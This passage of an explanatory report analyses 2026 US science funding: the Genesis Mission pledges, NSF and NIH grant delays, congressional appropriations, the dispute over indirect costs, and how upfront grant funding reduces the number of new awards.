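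Congress first appropriates research money, then an agency invites proposals, commits money to the winners and pays them as they spend it. A press release can come at any of these stages. For example, NSF announced X-Labs as a $1.5 billion program, but the teams it has picked so far are eligible for less than 1% of that in the first phase.

### The $5 billion pledge

Kratsios announced $5 billion for the Genesis Mission on 22 July. According to Kovac, Kratsios told the House committee that the money would come out of funding for NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total research funding would fall in 2027.

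The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and research facilities as the agencies' contributions. Only the awards and funding opportunities are clearly money for scientists. The Department of Veterans Affairs will contribute health records and genetic data, and NASA has more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. These data could be very useful, but they can't cover salaries. The White House doesn't give a value for the data, or break the $5 billion down by agency or by year. If agencies spend it all in one year, it would be 2.5% of the $200 billion research budget. Spread over four years, it would be about 0.6% a year.

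Funding amounts are known for two parts of the announcement. The Energy Department chose 278 projects that day, which average just over $1 million each if they all came from its $293 million call for proposals. Science Societies' *USDA and NSF launch new AI research initiatives under the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that NSF promised $400 million over four years for a network of 20 automated laboratories. That averages $5 million a year for each laboratory. Together the two amounts come to $693 million, or about 14% of the pledge. The Agriculture Department was still planning a competition for AI that can find useful traits in crops, according to the same article.

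Even the $400 million plan is partly an older idea. NSF announced up to $100 million for a network of this kind in 2025, before Trump launched the Genesis Mission.

This makes it hard to know how much money has moved. Suppose NSF was already going to spend $10 million on using AI to design materials. Putting that project under the Genesis Mission adds $10 million to the pledge without changing anyone's funding. If NSF instead pays for the project by dropping ten chemistry grants of $1 million each, the pledge still grows by $10 million, but ten chemists lose their funding. Donovan believes that a lot of the Energy Department's contribution is money taken from other research, which Darío Gil, who directs the mission, disputes. The agencies would have to publish what they spent on each field before and after the pledge to settle the matter.

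### The NSF grants that were late

Lawmakers at the July hearing also asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in grants that NSF had held up, and about "very large discrepancies" between its planned and actual spending for 2026. Kratsios said he wasn't aware of the details, but that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. NSF had lost many of the employees who process grants, which may also have slowed its spending.

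The delayed sum is about 11% of NSF's budget for the year. It would pay for 2,000 grants of $500,000 each, and it is larger than the combined cost of the Energy Department projects and NSF laboratories in the AI announcement.

NSF can normally commit its research money over two years, so a delay isn't necessarily a cut. But the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated. The Government Accountability Office found in August 2025 that NIH had broken this law earlier that year. NIH caught up on its spending before its fiscal year ended, partly by paying for several years of a grant at once, which let it spend its budget on fewer grants.

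### The October summit

On 8 October Trump hosted a summit named after Kratsios's report and announced science initiatives worth $6 billion. According to AIP's *The Week of Oct 12, 2026* (2026), the initiatives included AI projects and experiments with funding and peer review.

The sums in IANS's *Trump unveils $6 billion US science push* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the White House fact sheet, add up to about $5.9 billion. Sorting them by who pays gives a rather different impression from the headline:

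- Companies and philanthropies are providing $2.7 billion. Of this, $2.4 billion is computing and technology support for the Genesis Mission, and $310 million is for a new X-Labs Consortium that will support research teams.
- Another $2.8 billion comes from partnerships. NIH, the Energy Department and Biohub, a research organization funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, are putting $1.8 billion into computer models of cells. Universities, industry and the state of Georgia are involved in a $1 billion investment in scientific computing.
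- About $415 million comes from federal agencies alone. It covers a $215 million competition to develop a quantum computer, $100 million for graduate fellowships, and $100 million for instruments and automated laboratories.

Federal agencies are therefore the only named funders for about 7% of the package. They will also pay a possibly large share of the cell project.

The companies' $2.4 billion consists of computing credits and AI tools. Nvidia pledged $1 billion over five years, AMD $500 million, OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google $150 million each. The other six companies pledged the remaining $400 million. Credits are worth a lot to a scientist who needs to train a model, but they don't cover salaries or laboratory supplies. They may also cost the companies less than their stated value, since a company can offer time on computers that would otherwise sit idle.

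The graduate fellowships come closest to Kratsios's idea of funding individuals. They fund four-year doctorates that combine AI with science or engineering. If each doctorate costs $200,000, the $100 million would support 500 students. Universities will presumably receive part of this money too, since they award the doctorates.

The next table shows how far the main federal programs had got by early December.

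| Program | Sum | Who chooses the recipients | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission research teams | $293 million | Energy Department, after an open call | Chose 278 projects in July |
| Automated laboratories | $400 million over four years | NSF | Announced the network in July |
| Core research | Over $1.5 billion | NSF, mostly after ordinary merit review | Opened calls for proposals in August |
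| X-Labs | $1.5 billion over ten years | NSF, which decides again before each phase | Picked seven teams in December |
| Models of cells | $1.8 billion | NIH, Energy Department and Biohub | Launched in October |
| Quantum computer | $215 million | Energy Department, by competition | Opened the competition in October |
| Genesis Mission fellowships | $100 million | Energy Department | Announced in October |

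Most of the money in these programs goes to subjects the administration has chosen, through agencies that keep control of the selection. None of the programs gives working scientists money to pass on to others, and none uses golden tickets as its main method.

### NSF's September statement and the action plans

NSF has publicly promised more than any other large agency. Besides golden tickets and faster small grants, Stone's 10 September statement promises distributed review, new ways to measure novelty and a series of "Grand Research Challenges", for which NSF will set a goal and let scientists choose the method. Stone does not say how much money any of these will receive.

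The only large figure in the statement is $1.5 billion for core research, which is separate from the $1.5 billion for X-Labs. NSF opened the calls for core research proposals on 17 August. The sum equals about 17% of NSF's 2026 budget, but NSF funds core research every year, so most of this is its normal work on slightly different terms, mainly that scientists can now request funding for five years or longer.

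Longer grants reduce the number of winners unless the budget grows. NSF grants typically last about three years. At $200,000 a year, $1.5 billion would pay for 2,500 three-year grants but only 1,500 five-year grants. A scientist would need three five-year grants to cover 15 years, instead of five three-year grants, which partly offsets the loss. Applications should eventually fall as well, but in the first few years more people will be turned down.

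In October NSF announced plans for further programs that would build on the August calls. Its new Office of Metascience is supposed to decide which of the experiments should be expanded. Stone has promised that NSF will end the ones that don't work, but he hasn't said what counts as failure, which makes the promise harder to check.

The action plans were due on 19 October, but no agency appears to have published one by early December. Stone's statement is probably the best guide to NSF's plan, since it covers all four of the memorandum's priority practices. The plan must also include a timetable, but Stone mostly refers to "the coming weeks and months".

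NIH's plan matters more because NIH awards most of the money that review panels allocate. Before they write their next applications, scientists would want to know whether the plan commits NIH to a large trial of golden tickets or to very little. The president's 2028 budget request, due early in 2027, may give outsiders their first chance to see whether the plans changed anything.

### What Congress has decided

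Kratsios's forecast that research funding would fall in 2027 fits the president's request, but Congress doesn't have to follow it. It largely ignored the request for 2026:

| Agency | President's 2026 request ($ billion) | Enacted for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 27.5 | 48.7 |
| NSF | 3.9 | 8.75 |
| Energy Department's Office of Science | 7.1 | 8.4 |

Congress gave NSF more than twice what the president had asked for, and NIH nearly 80% more.

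For 2027, the administration asked for $3.96 billion for NSF, a 55% cut, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Other critics have put the cut at 53%. The House Appropriations Committee proposed $7 billion, a 20% cut, and its Senate counterpart proposed $8.83 billion, an increase of about 1%. The foundation campaigns against the administration's science policies, but McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, also reports a 20% cut for NSF in the House and a modest increase in the Senate. For NASA's science programs, she reports a 17% cut in the House and a small increase in the Senate.

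If the two chambers agree on the midpoint between their proposals, NSF would get about $7.9 billion, 10% less than in 2026. It may do better, judging by the previous year, when the House committee also proposed about $7 billion, the Senate committee proposed $9 billion, and the final amount was much closer to the Senate's figure. The Senate committee's 2027 drafts would also keep most other civilian research accounts near their 2026 levels, although the president requested deep cuts to nearly all of them.

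None of this is final until Congress agrees on the spending bills. The House committee finished its bills in June, but approved nearly all of them, including the one that funds NIH, on party-line votes, according to ACTS's *News from the Hill* (2026). The Senate committee did not publish its first drafts covering the main science agencies until November. In the meantime, agencies are running on the temporary law described in Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*. It expires on 11 December. Such laws normally continue the previous year's funding and stop agencies from using it to start new programs, so they can delay reforms as well as cuts.

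The NSF request is the clearest evidence of where the administration would move money if it could. The administration would cut NSF's budget sharply, concentrate the remainder on AI, quantum research and the Genesis Mission, and close the directorate that funds the social, behavioral and economic sciences. The Senate committee rejected the closure, while the House committee did not mention it. The Senate committee also complained that the administration had ignored earlier limits on cuts to individual directorates. It wants NSF to publish its calls for proposals on time.

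An agency can ignore instructions in a committee's report, which carry less force than the text of a law, but it risks annoying the people who write its budget. Congress could learn more from the spending plans that agencies have to file. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* repeats the usual requirement that each agency covered by that bill, including NIH, submit a plan within 45 days of enactment. Comparing those plans with the 2026 ones would show which programs had shrunk to make room for others.

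### The dispute over indirect costs

Universities still collect overhead at their negotiated rates, despite the administration's attempts in 2025 to cap those rates at 15%. NIH announced the first cap that February and expected it to save more than $4 billion a year.

A federal judge blocked the cap, and an appeals court upheld that decision in January 2026. The main legal obstacle is a provision that stops NIH from making across-the-board changes to the negotiated rates. Congress has included it in NIH's annual funding since 2018, after the first Trump administration tried to cut the rates. Judges also blocked similar caps at the Energy Department, NSF and the Defense Department.

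Congress has to renew these protections. The Senate's draft 2027 bills would have agencies keep using the rates negotiated for fiscal year 2024. The Stand Up for Science Foundation thinks this would make it hard for OMB to impose lower rates through its proposed grant rule. The bills would not block the rule. If Congress left the protections out of its final bills, the administration would have a much better chance of winning the next lawsuit.

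University associations have offered a compromise called the FAIR (Financial Accountability in Research) model. Universities would charge more of their costs to the projects that incur them, so a laboratory with expensive equipment would pay more than a mathematician. This would answer the complaint that nobody knows what overhead pays for, but it might not save the government much money.

Even if the cap succeeded and saved NIH $4 billion, the money would not automatically go to scientists. NIH could fund more research, build the shared facilities that Kratsios recommends, or ask Congress for a smaller budget. Universities would have to find another way to pay for buildings and safety staff, or do without some of them.

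### How upfront funding cuts the number of grants

Even if Congress cut nothing, the upfront funding that Kratsios and Vought want would temporarily reduce the number of new grants. For example, an agency with $1 billion a year and 2,000 five-year grants, each worth $500,000 a year, normally starts 400 grants annually. In the year it switches to upfront funding, it still owes $800 million on 1,600 continuing grants, and the remaining $200 million covers only 80 new ones at $2.5 million each.

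| Year after the switch | Owed on old grants ($ million) | Left for new grants ($ million) | New grants | All grants running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 80 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 160 | 1,440 |
| 3 | 400 | 600 | 240 | 1,280 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 320 | 1,200 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,200 |

The number of new grants is back to normal by the fifth year, but only 1,200 laboratories still have a grant then, because so few grants began in the first years after the switch. The number of laboratories with a grant doesn't return to 2,000 until the ninth year. Over those years scientists receive $2 billion less than they otherwise would have. The agency permanently holds that amount to cover later payments it has promised to current grantees, so the money isn't a saving.

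If 2,000 scientists apply each year, the success rate falls from 20% to 4% in the first year, then rises by four percentage points a year until it returns to 20% in the fifth. A young scientist who needs her first grant in the second year, when the rate is 8%, can't wait for it to recover.

NIH has already tried a partial version of this, after OMB told it in the summer of 2025 to spend half of its remaining grant money for that year on upfront funding. If the agency in the example did the same with half of its $200 million for new grants, it could start 240 grants (200 ordinary and 40 upfront) instead of 400, for a success rate of 12%.

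The share of applications that NIH funds actually fell by a similar amount, from about 20% before the current administration to 10% now, the latter figure coming from Michael Lauer, NIH's former head of outside research. Upfront funding probably explains much of the fall, but we can't tell how much from this comparison. NIH also lost staff and delayed awards, and a rise in applications would lower the rate even if the number of grants stayed the same.

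Agencies could reduce the drop in new grants by phasing in upfront funding slowly. If the agency in the example funded grants upfront with only a tenth of its new-grant money, it would start 368 grants in the first year, a drop of 8%, though the transition would take much longer. Congress could prevent the drop by adding $800 million in the first year, $600 million in the second, $400 million in the third and $200 million in the fourth. Taxpayers would then provide the same $2 billion that would otherwise come from awarding fewer grants. So far, the administration has asked for both upfront funding and smaller budgets.
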